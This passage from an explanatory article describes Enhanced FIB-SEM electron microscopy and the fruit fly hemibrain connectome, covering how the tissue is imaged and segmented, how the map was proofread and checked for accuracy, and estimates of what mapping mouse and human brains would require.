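# Enhanced FIB-SEM and the hemibrain connectome: what they imply for mapping and emulating brains

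## What is Enhanced FIB-SEM, and how does it image tissue for months without gaps?

Enhanced FIB-SEM (focused ion beam scanning electron microscopy) images blocks of brain tissue in three dimensions, finely enough to follow single nerve fibres. An ion beam shaves a few nanometres off the block, an electron beam images the new surface, and the cycle repeats. C. Shan Xu, Harald Hess and colleagues built the system at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute's Janelia Research Campus in Virginia, and *Enhanced FIB-SEM systems for large-volume 3D imaging* (Xu, Hayworth and colleagues, 2017) describes how it works. It runs for months, whereas standard FIB-SEM machines could run for only a few days. It supplied the images for the hemibrain, a 2020 wiring diagram of about 25,000 neurons in the fruit fly's central brain.

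Neurons are the cells that carry signals through a nervous system. Each has thin branches, called neurites, and passes signals to other neurons at contact points called synapses, mostly by releasing a chemical that the receiving cell detects. A connectome is a map of the neurons in a piece of nervous system and the synapses between them. Its most compact form is a graph in which the nodes are neurons and each link has a synapse count. In *A connectome and analysis of the adult Drosophila central brain*, Scheffer, Xu and colleagues (2020) treat that count as the strength of a connection because fly synapses vary much less in size than mammalian ones. They acknowledge that the count does not truly measure how strongly one cell drives another.

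To make such a map, someone has to trace every neurite back to its cell and find every synapse. Both jobs are hard in the fly. A typical fly synapse has one T-shaped transmitting structure, called a T-bar, which faces several receiving neurites. A dark patch called a postsynaptic density, or PSD, marks each receiving site. The brain is only about 250 micrometres across, and its finest neurites are usually around 50 nanometres thick but can be as thin as 15. An ordinary light microscope blurs together anything closer than roughly 200 nanometres, so it can't separate such neurites in a bundle. Electron microscopes can, but the tissue must first soak in osmium and other heavy metals, which bind to cell membranes and make them visible to electrons, and then in a resin that sets hard.

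### One cycle of milling and imaging

The hardened block sits on a metal post inside a vacuum chamber. A beam of gallium ions, accelerated through 30,000 volts, grazes the exposed face and knocks atoms off it. In *Ultrastructurally-smooth thick partitioning and volume stitching for larger-scale connectomics*, Hayworth, Xu and colleagues (2015) compare this to sand blasting and call the beam a "soft knife". The beam can be more than a hundred times wider than the layer it removes because the operator steers it with voltages and can hold it at a constant height against the surface. A solid knife needs an edge thinner than the slice it cuts, and diamond knives cut inconsistently at steps below about 20 nanometres.

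Next, an electron beam scans the fresh face point by point. Some electrons bounce back out of the tissue, more where there is heavy metal, and a detector counts them to set each pixel's brightness. The ion beam then removes another thin layer, and the cycle repeats. With the settings Xu and colleagues used for fly brain, each cycle removed 2 nanometres, and software aligned the images and merged every four into one. This produced a three-dimensional image made of small cubes, called voxels, each 8 nanometres on a side. Scanning takes most of the time. *3D Isotropic large-volume high-resolution enhanced FIB-SEM pipeline* (Pang and Xu, 2025) describes, step by step, a finer-grained run on cultured cells in which milling took about 5 seconds of each one-minute cycle.

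Milling thin layers helps only if the image comes from tissue near the surface, and electrons penetrate deeper when they land with more energy. In simulations by Xu and colleagues, a boundary between stained and unstained tissue produced half of its full change in contrast at a depth of 5 nanometres when the landing energy was 800 electronvolts, and at 11 nanometres when it was 1,200. Lower energies therefore give sharper depth resolution, but the contrast between stained and unstained tissue vanishes below about 600 electronvolts.

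### Why resolution in depth matters

The main rival method is serial-section transmission electron microscopy (TEM), which passes electrons through slices cut with a diamond knife, typically about 40 nanometres thick. The images resolve detail of around 4 nanometres within the plane of a slice, but none through its thickness. A 20-nanometre neurite that crosses the slices at right angles appears as a clean dot in each one. If it turns and runs along a slice, it shares every pixel with whatever lies above or below it in that slice, and the tracer can easily lose it.

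Neurites run at every angle, so Xu and colleagues judge a microscope by its resolution along its worst axis. FIB-SEM images can be isotropic, with the same resolution in all three dimensions. The team took fly tissue imaged at 4 nanometres in every direction and averaged ten layers at a time to imitate 40-nanometre slices. Seen from the side, the averaged data lost much of their detail. The averaging only roughly imitates real slices, because the microscopes used for such slices produce contrast differently from FIB-SEM.

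A better test comes from the medulla, a region of the fly's visual system built of repeating columns that match the facets of the eye. Janelia's researchers had mapped one column from 40-nanometre TEM sections. They then used FIB-SEM to image a central column and its six neighbours in two weeks, with isotropic 10-nanometre voxels. Xu and colleagues report that the FIB-SEM data yielded 50% more synaptic connections within a single column than the TEM data. Reconstruction, which includes finding synapses, dividing the image into cells and correcting the software's mistakes, was three to five times faster. They attribute both gains to the finer depth resolution. They say easier alignment also sped up the work, because an intact block does not tear or stretch as loose slices do.

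Takemura, Nern and colleagues (2017), in *The comprehensive connectome of a neural substrate for 'ON' motion detection*, estimated that the seven columns still took about 6,000 person-hours of manual work to mark synapses and 4,000 to correct the segmentation. On T4 cells, which respond to movement in one direction, they counted 33% more synapses from the two main input cell types than in the TEM map.

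The microscope may not account for all of this improvement, because the two projects used different specimens and differed in more than resolution. Takemura and colleagues found many more synapses than before for three lesser input types, but they attribute this mainly to the older project having densely traced only one column, which left out synapses at the outer ends of the T4 branches. They give image quality as the secondary reason. The difference in tracing should affect the 50% figure less, since that figure compares like with like inside one column. The direction of the result seems safe, though the exact size of the advantage is less certain.

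The TEM images had the advantage of covering a larger area, which let the earlier team follow some cells across 18 surrounding columns. From those tracings, the team proposed that a small spatial offset between two inputs lets T4 cells detect direction. Takemura and colleagues could not reproduce the offset, but they could not refute it either, because most cells of one input type extended beyond the side of the FIB-SEM volume.

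### Slow imaging and short runs

FIB-SEM had long been limited to small volumes. According to Scheffer and colleagues, two separate problems limited commercial machines to less than 0.01% of a fly brain.

One limitation was slow imaging. A transmission microscope records all the pixels of an image at once, with a far larger current, while a scanning microscope records them one at a time. The scanning beam also has to stay under about 10 nanoamperes, because a stronger one spreads and blurs the picture, and few of its electrons bounce back to be counted. A technician can add more stain to a thin slice after cutting it, but not to the face of a solid block.

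The other problem was that runs ended too soon. On a standard machine, the focus drifts within a day or two, and the gallium source needs reheating every few days and replacement after three or four months. Pumps also fail, and rooms warm up. With most microscopes, the operator can just take the picture again. In FIB-SEM, milling destroys each layer, so a missed layer can't be imaged later. Before the redesign, the machine could take tens or even hundreds of cycles to settle after a restart, leaving a gap of up to 100 nanometres. A 50-nanometre neurite can enter a gap that wide and come out somewhere else, leaving no way to tell which fragment on the far side belongs to it.

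### Counting more of the right electrons

The speed gain came from changing which electrons reach which detector. When the beam strikes the block, two kinds of electron come off. Backscattered electrons are beam electrons that have bounced off atoms in the sample. They keep much of their energy and carry the contrast between stained membrane and unstained cell interior. Secondary electrons are electrons the beam has knocked loose from the sample. They have less than 50 electronvolts and are far more numerous, but their signal also shows electric charging, scratches and burn marks on the surface.

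On the Zeiss microscopes at Janelia, the usual choice for FIB-SEM is an energy-selective detector that accepts only backscattered electrons. Its contrast is excellent, about 40 to 50%, but it catches less than about 1% as many electrons as the in-column detector, a ring around the beam that collects both backscattered and secondary electrons and has a contrast of only about 10%. Xu and colleagues put a positive voltage on the sample, about +600 volts. Because electrons are negative, this pulls the slow secondary ones back onto the block, while most of the fast backscattered ones still escape. The in-column detector then collects mainly backscattered electrons, and its wide opening lets it catch about half of them.

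Why this saves time follows from the arithmetic of counting. If a pixel on a membrane yields Nm electrons and a pixel inside the cell yields Nc, the signal is the difference between them, and the noise is roughly the square root of their average:

SNR = (Nm − Nc) / √((Nm + Nc) / 2)

In one of the team's mouse-brain images, the counts were about 720 and 630, for a signal-to-noise ratio of about 3.5. This ratio grows with the square root of the count, so doubling it takes four times as many electrons and, at a fixed beam current, four times as long on each pixel. A detector that catches more electrons from the same beam reduces that time. In tests on a thin section of fly brain, +600 volts nearly doubled the contrast of the in-column detector, to around 20%. Its signal-to-noise ratio was then about twice that of the energy-selective detector. Xu and colleagues put the overall gain in imaging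 speed at about tenfold.

The voltage has an upper limit of +600 volts, above which the sample begins to pull back the useful electrons too. When the milling was steady and the surface artefacts were mild enough for software to remove, the team got its best signal at lower voltages, between 0 and +400 volts.

### Keeping the cut steady

Faster imaging alone would only have made the next breakdown come earlier in the stack. Faults in the ion beam do the most harm. If the beam slips, it can remove up to a micrometre of unimaged tissue, which is 125 layers of 8-nanometre voxels.

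To prevent this, the machine monitors the milling and corrects the beam's position. The beam grazes the face of the block, so part of it strikes the tissue and part flies past. Boergens and Denk had already shown how to use the part that misses. A Faraday cup, a metal cup that measures the current of charged particles entering it, catches these ions, and subtracting their current from that of the whole beam gives the current hitting the sample. The controller lifts the beam when this current rises, which means the beam has dipped too far into the block, and lowers it when the current falls. Xu and colleagues added a ring-shaped cup around the first, which catches scattered ions and debris and so tracks the rate of milling more directly. This outer cup gave the most even layers because its signal hardly changes when the gallium source does. The control loop runs ten times a second.

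Software also monitors the room temperature, the beam currents, the sharpness of the images and how far each image has shifted from the one before. It calculates a normal range for each quantity from recent readings, for example three times the interquartile range of the last 100. A reading outside the normal range triggers an email to the operator or, if the deviation is large, stops the run before the beam can do damage. The system also has backup power, cooling water and air, which the engineers tuned so that even a switch between air handlers changes the room temperature by less than half a degree.

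Restarting is harder than stopping quickly. The ion beam must be realigned with the surface to within nanometres, which the feedback loop now does without trial cuts. The electron image must also stabilise, because the block's temperature and electric charge reach a steady state during a run and drift out of it during a pause. The team noticed that the loss of focus after a restart was correlated with a sideways shift of the image. That shift is easy to measure, so software could use it to correct the focus until the machine settled. Focus now returns immediately or within one frame.

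Ordinary drift needs correction too, but stopping to refocus by hand would disturb the milling. Instead, the microscope takes a few frames of the normal run slightly above and below focus. For each frame, software makes a slightly blurred copy and a heavily blurred copy, subtracts one from the other, and averages the squared difference over all pixels. A higher value means more fine detail. The peak of a parabola fitted to these values gives the best focus, which the microscope uses for the frames that follow. It repeats the routine every 200 frames or every few hours without losing imaging time.

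Two hardware changes complete the design. Commercial instruments mount the ion and electron columns 52 to 55 degrees apart, which suits many kinds of work but leaves the milled face tilted under the electron beam. Janelia set them at 90 degrees by fixing an FEI ion column to a Zeiss microscope. The electron beam then hits the face at a right angle, and the gap between lens and sample shrinks from about 5 millimetres to under 3, which sharpens the image and brings more electrons to the detector. A lens that close collects debris from milling, so a mechanical shutter covers it whenever the ion beam is on. The shutter kept the column clean through hundreds of thousands of cycles. It also reduced drift after a pause, which made the restart correction unnecessary in most cases.

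Xu and colleagues tested the system in a 100-day run on a fly's optic lobe, the part of the brain that processes vision. The machine imaged a block of about 180 × 100 × 50 micrometres, or 900,000 cubic micrometres, in 8-nanometre voxels. Scheffer and colleagues put the practical limit of a conventional machine at roughly 1,000 cubic micrometres. The run stopped more than 20 times on schedule to renew the gallium source, and several more times because something broke, including a complete pump failure and the loss of the tip that emits the electrons. Xu and colleagues found only one noticeable flaw from these stops in the finished volume. They checked the images by eye, so they may have missed smaller faults, but visible breaks matter most for tracing neurites.

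The team acknowledged that few of the parts were new. When one reviewer of the 2017 paper complained that no other laboratory could rebuild the system from its description, Xu and colleagues added detail but replied that most of the customisation was standard engineering done in software. Another reviewer, Stephen Smith, thought the machine was beyond the reach of normal biology laboratories. By 2025 Pang and Xu were running one at Yale, so the design can be used elsewhere, though Xu, one of its inventors, had moved there too.

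### Cutting a brain into slabs

Even when the microscope runs reliably, damage to the resin limits how long the block can be along the ion beam's path. The electron beam alters the resin as it scans, and the ion beam then cuts the altered resin unevenly. This unevenness grows along the ion beam's path. Once the block is longer than 60 to 100 micrometres in that direction, which is less than half the length of a fly brain, streaks and waves of uneven thickness spoil the images.

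The solution is to cut the brain into slabs first. Hayworth had led the development of the method, called hot-knife sectioning, two years before the 2017 paper. The slabs are 20 micrometres thick, hundreds of times thicker than a TEM section, and at that thickness hard resin crumbles under a cold blade. Researchers in the 1960s had found that warming the surface softens it enough to cut, but their metal blades probably damaged the slab faces. Hayworth and colleagues used a heated diamond knife. About 60 °C worked best, because cooler slabs curled and hotter ones distorted. Water, the normal lubricant, left damaged faces at this thickness. Oil did much better, and vibrating the knife at ultrasonic frequency stopped the remaining sticking and slipping.

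The microscope then images each slab separately. The cut faces are smooth but slightly uneven, so software finds the face in every image and flattens it into a plane. It then warps the face of one slab to match the face of the next, and joins the two volumes. About 30 nanometres of tissue is lost at each cut, comparable to losing a single TEM section.

To test whether neurites can still be traced across a cut, Hayworth and colleagues had two people independently trace 406 closely packed neurites across one cut in a fly brain. One or both tracers found 8 ambiguous, so 98% were traceable. That is good for a single cut, but a long neurite may cross many. If each crossing carried an independent 2% risk, about 18% of neurites that crossed ten cuts would have at least one ambiguous join. The figure should be lower for main branches, which are thicker than most neurites in densely packed tissue.

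The method also depends on how the tissue is prepared. In *En bloc preparation of Drosophila brains enables high-throughput FIB-SEM connectomics*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2022) developed a heavier metal stain that roughly doubled the volume a machine could image in a day. The stain made the brain hard to cut cleanly, but coating the brain in a layer of protein before staining prevented this.

Cutting tissue into slabs also lets several microscopes image one brain at the same time. The fly's whole central nervous system, brain and nerve cord together, is about 700 micrometres wide and more than 1,000 long. For the male fly connectome in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (2025), Janelia's team cut this tissue into 66 slabs and imaged them on seven microscopes over the course of a year.

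## What did it take to build the hemibrain connectome, and how accurate is it?

The hemibrain covers 54% by volume of the neuropil in one fly's central brain. Neuropil is the tissue where neurites run and form synapses. In flies, the neurons' cell bodies sit outside it, in a layer at the brain's surface. The imaged block includes most of the right half of the central brain and part of the left, but leaves out most of the optic lobes and the lowest part of the brain. Scheffer and colleagues reconstructed about 25,000 neurons in this block and about 20 million synapses between them.

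Software detected 9.5 million T-bars (transmitting structures) and 64 million PSDs (receiving sites) in the volume, or 6.7 PSDs for each T-bar. Each pairing of a T-bar with a PSD counts as one synapse. In 20 million of these pairings, a little under a third of those detected, both sides belong to a reconstructed neuron.

The edges of the block cut through many cells, so the neuron count also depends on which of them are included. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (2024) describes FlyWire, a later connectome of an entire female fly brain. The paper reports that the hemibrain has about 20,000 nearly complete neurons, with 14 million synapses between them.

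### From one fly to 26 trillion voxels

The brain came from a five-day-old female fly, which the team dissected an hour and a half after the lights came on in her cage. Age, diet and time of day affect the details of a fly's circuits, so using one animal at least holds these constant when researchers compare brain regions.

Hot-knife sectioning cut the brain into 37 slabs, and two Enhanced FIB-SEM microscopes imaged 13 consecutive ones. This produced 26 trillion voxels, each with one of 256 shades of grey. Software removed streaks left by the ion beam, aligned the layers within each slab and corrected for uneven milling. It then flattened the slabs and joined them into one volume.

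The next step was segmentation, which assigns each voxel to a cell. Most earlier software first used a classifier to score whether each voxel looked like a boundary between cells, then used a second algorithm to group the voxels between boundaries. Januszewski, Maitin-Shepard and colleagues (2016), in *Flood-Filling Networks*, pointed out that the classifier was trained without regard to how the second algorithm would use its output. A tiny gap in a membrane hardly changes the average boundary score, but it can make the second algorithm merge two neurons.

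A flood-filling network replaces both stages and builds up one neuron at a time. It starts from a seed, a single voxel far from any apparent membrane. The network takes in a small box of the image around the seed, 33 × 33 × 17 voxels in the original version, along with a mask of the same size that records which voxels already belong to the object. It then computes the probability that each voxel in the box belongs to the same cell as the seed. The software saves these probabilities and checks six planes around the centre of the box, one in each direction. If the most probable voxel on a plane has a probability of at least 0.9, the box moves to that voxel and the network runs again, using the partly filled mask. The neuron grows outward this way until the box has nowhere new to move, and the software then starts from another seed.

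The hemibrain's training data were about five billion labelled voxels from two of its 13 slabs. Networks trained on these data did poorly on the other slabs, where the images looked different. Labelling new data in every slab would have been slow, so the team instead altered the images to resemble those from the labelled slabs, using a cycle-consistent generative adversarial network (CycleGAN). One network, the generator, alters images from an unfamiliar slab. Another, the discriminator, is trained to tell the altered images from real images of a labelled slab, while the generator is trained to make it fail. This alone could reward the generator for adding membranes that aren't there, so the method also requires that a reverse transformation recover the original image, which discourages adding or losing detail. Once the images were altered, the training data from two slabs were enough for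 all 13.

### Joining too much on purpose

Segmentation software makes two kinds of mistake: false splits, which break one neuron into pieces, and false merges, which join two neurons into one. Earlier projects tried hard to avoid merges. In the original flood-filling networks, later passes could not raise a voxel's probability once it had dropped below one half. Januszewski and colleagues also scored every part of a merged segment as wrong, because merges took much more effort to fix by hand than splits.

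The first pass over the hemibrain was similarly cautious. Only 0.25% of the total path length lay in segments that contained a false merge. The expected run length, roughly the average length of correctly traced neurite around a randomly chosen point, was 163 micrometres. Scheffer and colleagues then used flood-filling networks to join the fragments aggressively, which raised the expected run length to 585 micrometres but also raised the false-merge rate to 27.6%.

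They accepted this because new tools had made merges much easier to fix. Two neurons stuck together usually have an odd shape, which people still recognised far better than software did. A proofreader could mark points that belonged to different neurons, and the program would split the shape in real time. The aggressive joining also reconnected many fragments that people would otherwise have had to join one by one.

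Even so, the output needed a lot of correction. Stephen Plaza, who managed the Janelia team that did this work, wrote in *My EM Data is Segmented. Now What?* (2019) that some neurons appeared to be perfect while others had major errors. He thought the uncorrected segmentation was good enough to show which brain regions connect to which, but he would not yet call it a connectome.

### Finding the synapses

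Software also had to find the synapses. The team estimated that checking every predicted connection by hand, at 1,000 per person per day, would take more than 230 working years.

The first detector produced false alarms, for example on dense core vesicles (small packets of signalling chemicals), so the team trained a second network to filter these out. People then labelled every synapse in small sample cubes from different brain regions. The team found that the software was missing too many synapses in some places and trained another classifier to find more. Finally, they ran a separately designed detector, kept synapses that either system rated with high confidence, and removed those that both rated low.

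The team measured the software's synapse detection by precision (the share of reported synapses that are real) and recall (the share of real synapses that the software finds). Human proofreaders typically reach about 0.9 on both measures for T-bars and 0.8 for PSDs, so the labels used as the standard are also somewhat uncertain.

### Fifty person-years of correction

Proofreading took more than 50 person-years over about two calendar years. *Autoproof* (2025), a paper on automating proofreading, calls it intractable to ensure that an entire segmentation of this size is correct, so proofreaders have to choose which errors to fix.

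Proofreaders of the hemibrain first split the large false merges, a step known as cleaving. They then joined the biggest remaining pieces, guided by software suggestions, until the main shape of each neuron emerged. This took relatively few decisions and gave an almost complete catalogue of neurons early on. They spent the rest of the time attaching orphans, isolated fragments not yet assigned to a neuron, starting with those that would change the connections most. They gave extra attention to the mushroom body, a centre for learning, and the central complex, which is involved in navigation.

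The finished graph has about 25,000 nodes and 3 million links. Even with each link assigned to a brain region, it takes up only 26 megabytes, about a millionth the size of the images.

### How many of the reported connections are real?

No complete connectome of a fly brain existed to check the hemibrain against, so Scheffer and colleagues tested it in parts. To check neuron shapes, several proofreaders reviewed each cell and compared it with light-microscope images and other cells of the same type, where available. The team also made a second connectome from a different segmentation and inspected the places where the two differed.

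To check the connections, the team sampled 1,735 neurons from 1,518 cell types. On each neuron they picked 25 connections at its T-bars and 25 at its PSDs, about 86,000 in all, and checked whether each synapse was real and belonged to the right neuron. The median precision was 88% for both T-bars and PSDs, and 90% of cell types scored at least 70%. The worst score was 12%, for a neuron with only 17 T-bars, some of which were hard to judge even by eye. The team corrected the few worst cases afterwards.

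An error rate of about one in eight matters little when two neurons share 20 synapses, but a link based on one synapse is real only if that synapse was identified correctly. The team therefore checked more than 5,500 single-synapse links across 57 brain regions and found that, on average, 76% were real.

They also checked whether errors cluster. In 100 pairs of neurons joined by exactly two synapses, 79% of the individual synapses were correct. If errors were independent, both synapses would be wrong in (1 − 0.79)², or 4.4%, of the pairs. In fact, both were wrong in 3%. This is encouraging, but the sample came from one region and contained only about three pairs with both synapses wrong, so it could not rule out moderate clustering.

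### What incomplete tracing leaves out

All of these tests concern connections that the hemibrain includes, but it also lacks many that exist. More than 90% of its T-bars belong to identified neurons, because T-bars usually sit on thicker neurites. But PSDs are mostly on thin twigs, which are hard for people and software to trace back to a cell.

Completeness, the share of a region's PSDs with both sides of the synapse in traced neurons, therefore ranges from 85% in one part of the mushroom body to 16% in a small region called the cantle. It is 19% in the lateral horn, which handles smells. *Information flow, cell types and stereotypy in a full olfactory connectome* (2021) compares connections there, which first required another round of partly manual review of the neurons concerned.

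Scheffer and colleagues argue that a partial sample is enough to find the strong connections. Suppose that proofreaders have traced a fraction *c* of the synapses in a region, and that each synapse is equally likely to be among them. The chance of missing every synapse in a connection of *n* synapses is then

P(missed) = (1 − c)ⁿ

With half the synapses traced, a ten-synapse connection goes unnoticed with probability 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. The same formula gives much worse odds in the least complete regions:

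| Region | Completeness | 1 synapse missed | 3 synapses missed | 10 synapses missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom body (pedunculus) | 85% | 15% | 0.3% | under 0.001% |
| Fan-shaped body | 62% | 38% | 5% | 0.006% |
| Superior medial protocerebrum (right) | 34% | 66% | 29% | 1.6% |
| Lateral horn | 19% | 81% | 53% | 12% |

The formula assumes that synapses go missing independently. This can fail if several of them sit on the same twig, since one untraced twig removes them all. If all ten synapses of a connection were on a single twig and proofreaders had attached half the twigs, the chance of missing the connection would be 50% instead of 0.1%. The missing synapses are also not a random sample, because proofreaders attached the most important fragments first, leaving the missing synapses concentrated on small twigs.

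To test the argument, the team did more proofreading in the ellipsoid body, a ring-shaped part of the central complex, and compared about 40,000 connections before and after. If the earlier sample had been representative, existing connections should have gained synapses and few strong new ones should have appeared. Almost all the connections that changed gained synapses, and none lost more than five. Only two new connections had more than ten synapses.

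The result supports the argument in well-traced regions but provides little evidence about the lateral horn, because the ellipsoid body is a favourable place to test it. The ellipsoid body ended up 81% complete, and connected neurons there share about ten synapses on average, compared with around three in several other large regions.

Scheffer and colleagues advise users to treat a reported connection of ten or more synapses as real and strong, and possibly stronger than the count suggests. Dividing the count by the region's completeness gives a rough estimate of the true number. A reported connection of one or two synapses may not exist, and a count of zero between neurons that share a region does not rule out a weak connection. The team recommends ignoring connections of three or fewer synapses unless a study depends on weak ones.

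Martinez, Matelsky and colleagues (2026) found in *Connectome quality converges predictably to reveal optimal stopping points during proofreading* that simple measures of the whole network stabilise predictably as corrections accumulate. This helps researchers studying the network's overall structure decide when further proofreading is no longer worthwhile, but a particular weak connection can still be missing after these measures have stabilised.

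### Comparison with a second brain

FlyWire provides an outside check on the hemibrain because a different team built it from serial-section TEM images of a different female, using other segmentation software. The share of synapses attached to neurons was broadly similar in the two datasets. Across the FlyWire brain, it was about 94% for the transmitting side and 45% for the receiving side. Untraced twigs are therefore a problem for both imaging methods, despite FIB-SEM's finer depth resolution.

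Schlegel, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila*, compared the hemibrain neuron by neuron with FlyWire, a reconstruction of another fly's brain. From a manually checked sample, they estimated that 99% of hemibrain neurons closely match a FlyWire neuron in shape. This is good evidence that the main branches are right, because two independent reconstructions are unlikely to contain the same mistakes.

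The hemibrain's cell types were less reproducible. A cell type is a group of neurons with similar shapes and connections, and biologists use types to refer to the same cells in different animals. The hemibrain team had sorted 22,594 neurons into more than 5,000 types, most of them new. Schlegel and colleagues looked in FlyWire for the 5,235 types based on shape and found 56% of them unambiguously. They had to merge or split another 13% and could not reliably find the remaining 32%. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* accordingly reports that over 44% of hemibrain types needed revision.

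Some types failed because the edge of the hemibrain had cut off a distinguishing branch. Schlegel and colleagues think the larger cause was individual variation, which is hard to recognise from one side of one brain. The hemibrain team had deliberately split types when in doubt, reasoning that later researchers could easily merge them, but this often turned out to be wrong. When Schlegel and colleagues re-sorted one large group of neurons in the fan-shaped body, the 146 hemibrain types became 114, and a third of the old types had their members shuffled between new ones, which merging alone could not have fixed.

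Under their newer definition, neurons form a type if each one resembles a matching group in a second brain more closely than it resembles any other neuron in its own. Types defined this way seem to need less revision. When the male fly connectome became available, its makers revised the types of only about 4% of FlyWire's neurons, although this is a percentage of neurons, not of types like the 44%. The revisions to the hemibrain changed its type labels but not its tracing of individual neurons and synapses.

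The connections followed the pattern that Scheffer and colleagues had predicted. Schlegel and colleagues pooled the synapses between each pair of cell types into a single link and found only 53% of the hemibrain's links in FlyWire. But the two halves of the FlyWire brain shared only about 60% of their links, so differences between animals or microscopes do not explain most of the disagreement. A link with a single synapse in the hemibrain had a 42% chance of appearing in a given half of FlyWire. Links with more than ten synapses recurred over 90% of the time. They made up 16% of all links but contained about 79% of the synapses.

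Synapse counts are less reliable than the existence of strong links. Links with 30 synapses in the hemibrain averaged 29 in FlyWire, but a quarter of them had fewer than 13 there. Some of this difference is real variation between flies and some is error. Schlegel and colleagues modelled the errors for the two halves of FlyWire and found that these errors could account for differences of up to about 30%.

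### Findings from one partial brain

Some of the hemibrain's biological findings hold up well against these errors, including the finding that paths through the fly brain are short. Even counting only connections of at least five synapses, three-quarters of all pairs of neurons are linked through fewer than three intermediate neurons. In an electronic circuit with about as many components, a typical path passes through 60 of them. Missing connections can't explain the short paths, since adding them could only shorten the paths further.

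In the ellipsoid body, 25 neurons of a type called ER4d all connect to one another in both directions, making 600 connections with an average of 55 synapses each. If neurons there connected at random at the region's usual rate of 19%, the chance of all 600 connections being present would be 0.19⁶⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁴³². The accuracy tests also give the most support to connections this strong.

It is harder to know how far such findings apply to other flies. Chris Doe, who reviewed Scheffer and colleagues' paper for the journal *eLife*, noted that the dataset contains only one example of most neurons, because it covers one side of one brain. Schlegel and colleagues later found that the hemibrain fly and the FlyWire fly differed widely in their number of Kenyon cells, the main neurons of the mushroom body. The hemibrain fly had 1,917 on its mapped side, while the FlyWire fly had 2,580 and 2,597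 on its two sides. All three counts fall within the range earlier studies had reported. Diet may have contributed to the difference, since going without protein as a larva can raise the number of one kind of Kenyon cell.

The cropped volume also limits the map. In the less studied regions, which account for nearly 70% of the cell types, about 40% of the neurons extend beyond the imaged block, so the hemibrain shows only some of their inputs and outputs. It also lacks the nerve cord, which contains most of the circuits that move the legs and wings, so no one can use it to trace a signal from the fly's senses to its muscles.

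## Could this method map a mouse or human brain, and how long would it take?

The best evidence of how fast Enhanced FIB-SEM images a large volume is the male CNS (central nervous system) connectome, which covers a male fly's brain and nerve cord. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* reports that seven machines took 13 months to image 0.082 cubic millimetres as 160 trillion 8-nanometre voxels. In *A connectomics milestone*, Januszewski and Jain (2026) call the connectome the largest brain map so far by number of neurons.

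A mouse brain is about 6,000 times the size of that volume. At the same rate, imaging one would take about 46,000 machine-years, so Enhanced FIB-SEM can't realistically map a whole mouse brain unless it becomes far faster. Other microscopes are already far faster, but most have lower depth resolution.

### The price of finer detail

Xu and colleagues describe how the speed of imaging depends on its resolution. If each voxel needs the same number of electrons, the volume imaged per unit of time is proportional to

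dV/dt = δ³ × I(δ)

where δ is the resolution and I(δ) is the beam current the microscope can use at that resolution. Finer resolution reduces both factors. Each voxel covers less tissue, and a sharper beam carries less current, so it must stay on each voxel for longer to deliver enough electrons.

The team's beam resolved 5.5 nanometres at a current of 4 nanoamperes, but they had to reduce the current to 0.08 nanoamperes to resolve 2.7 nanometres. Doubling the resolution therefore meant imaging 8 times as many voxels in the same volume and spending about 50 times as long on each, so imaging was about 400 times slower. In 100 days, the machine could image a cube 100 micrometres on a side at the coarser setting but only 14 micrometres at the finer one.

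Slower imaging can save human work, however. The team spent ten days imaging a cube of fly brain 8 micrometres on a side in 4-nanometre voxels. Imaging it at the usual 8 nanometres would have taken about two hours, but they expected the result to need hundreds of hours of proofreading. To find a compromise, they took sharp images, degraded them by computer to imitate faster imaging, and compared how well software and people could trace the neurons. Voxels of about 8 nanometres worked best for flies.

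Mouse brains may not need to be imaged with such small voxels, because their neurites and synapses are larger. Xu and colleagues thought 16 nanometres should be enough to trace mouse circuits. By the formula, that change in voxel size alone would make imaging eight times faster, and raising the beam current, if possible, would speed it up further. Mouse tissue also shows stronger contrast after staining, so each voxel takes less time to image.

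### From a fly to a mouse

In 2017, Xu and colleagues estimated that one machine would need about 100 years to image a cubic millimetre at fly settings. Imaging for the male CNS connectome took close to that rate. Seven machines worked for 13 months, which is 7.6 machine-years, or about 92 machine-years per cubic millimetre. This figure includes repairs and idle periods, so the machines must have been somewhat faster while running.

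The team projected that mouse tissue in 16-nanometre voxels would take 8 machine-years per cubic millimetre. They estimated an eightfold gain in speed from only limited data comparing fly and mouse samples. An eightfold gain would cut 100 years to 12.5, so the figure of 8 looks optimistic. Allowing for slab cutting and maintenance, they thought four machines would need about 3 years, or 12 machine-years in all.

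No one appears to have tested this projection at full scale. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) lists the electron microscope reconstructions in commonly studied animals. The only mouse entry is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex from MICrONS, a US research project that used serial-section TEM.

According to the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience*, a whole mouse brain is about 500 times as large as the MICrONS sample. For the human brain, Zanichelli and colleagues put one cubic millimetre at 0.00007% of the total, which implies a volume of about 1.4 million cubic millimetres. The two imaging rates then give these totals, with one byte of storage per voxel:

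| Brain | Fly settings (8 nm) | 2017 projection for mouse tissue (16 nm) |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse, 500 mm³ | 46,000 machine-years; 980 petabytes | 4,000 machine-years; 120 petabytes |
| Human, 1.4 million mm³ | 130 million machine-years; 2.7 million petabytes | 11 million machine-years; 340,000 petabytes |

Even at the faster rate, finishing a mouse brain in ten years would take 400 machines running nonstop, or 600 with the team's allowance for overhead.

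Storage is a smaller obstacle for the mouse. *The Mind of a Mouse*, a 2020 commentary in *Cell*, also estimates roughly 1,000 petabytes and says that a mouse connectome would probably be the largest project in biology by data size. Zanichelli and colleagues report that new compression methods can shrink such images by a factor of up to 128, which would reduce 980 petabytes to about 8 petabytes.

More machines would not solve the problem of tracing neurites between slabs. An axon, the long branch that carries a neuron's output, can run for many millimetres in a mouse. One that ran 5 millimetres straight across 20-micrometre slabs would cross 250 cuts. In flies, Hayworth and colleagues measured a 2% risk of an ambiguous join at each cut. At that rate, fewer than 1% of such axons would cross all 250 cuts without one. This estimate is pessimistic because mouse neurites are generally thicker than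 a fly's, but the risk would still have to fall to about 0.04% per cut for 90% of these axons to have no ambiguous joins.

Preparing the tissue is another difficulty. *The Mind of a Mouse* mentions the need to stain nearly a cubic centimetre of brain evenly with osmium and then section it without losing any.

### Proofreading turned out cheaper than expected

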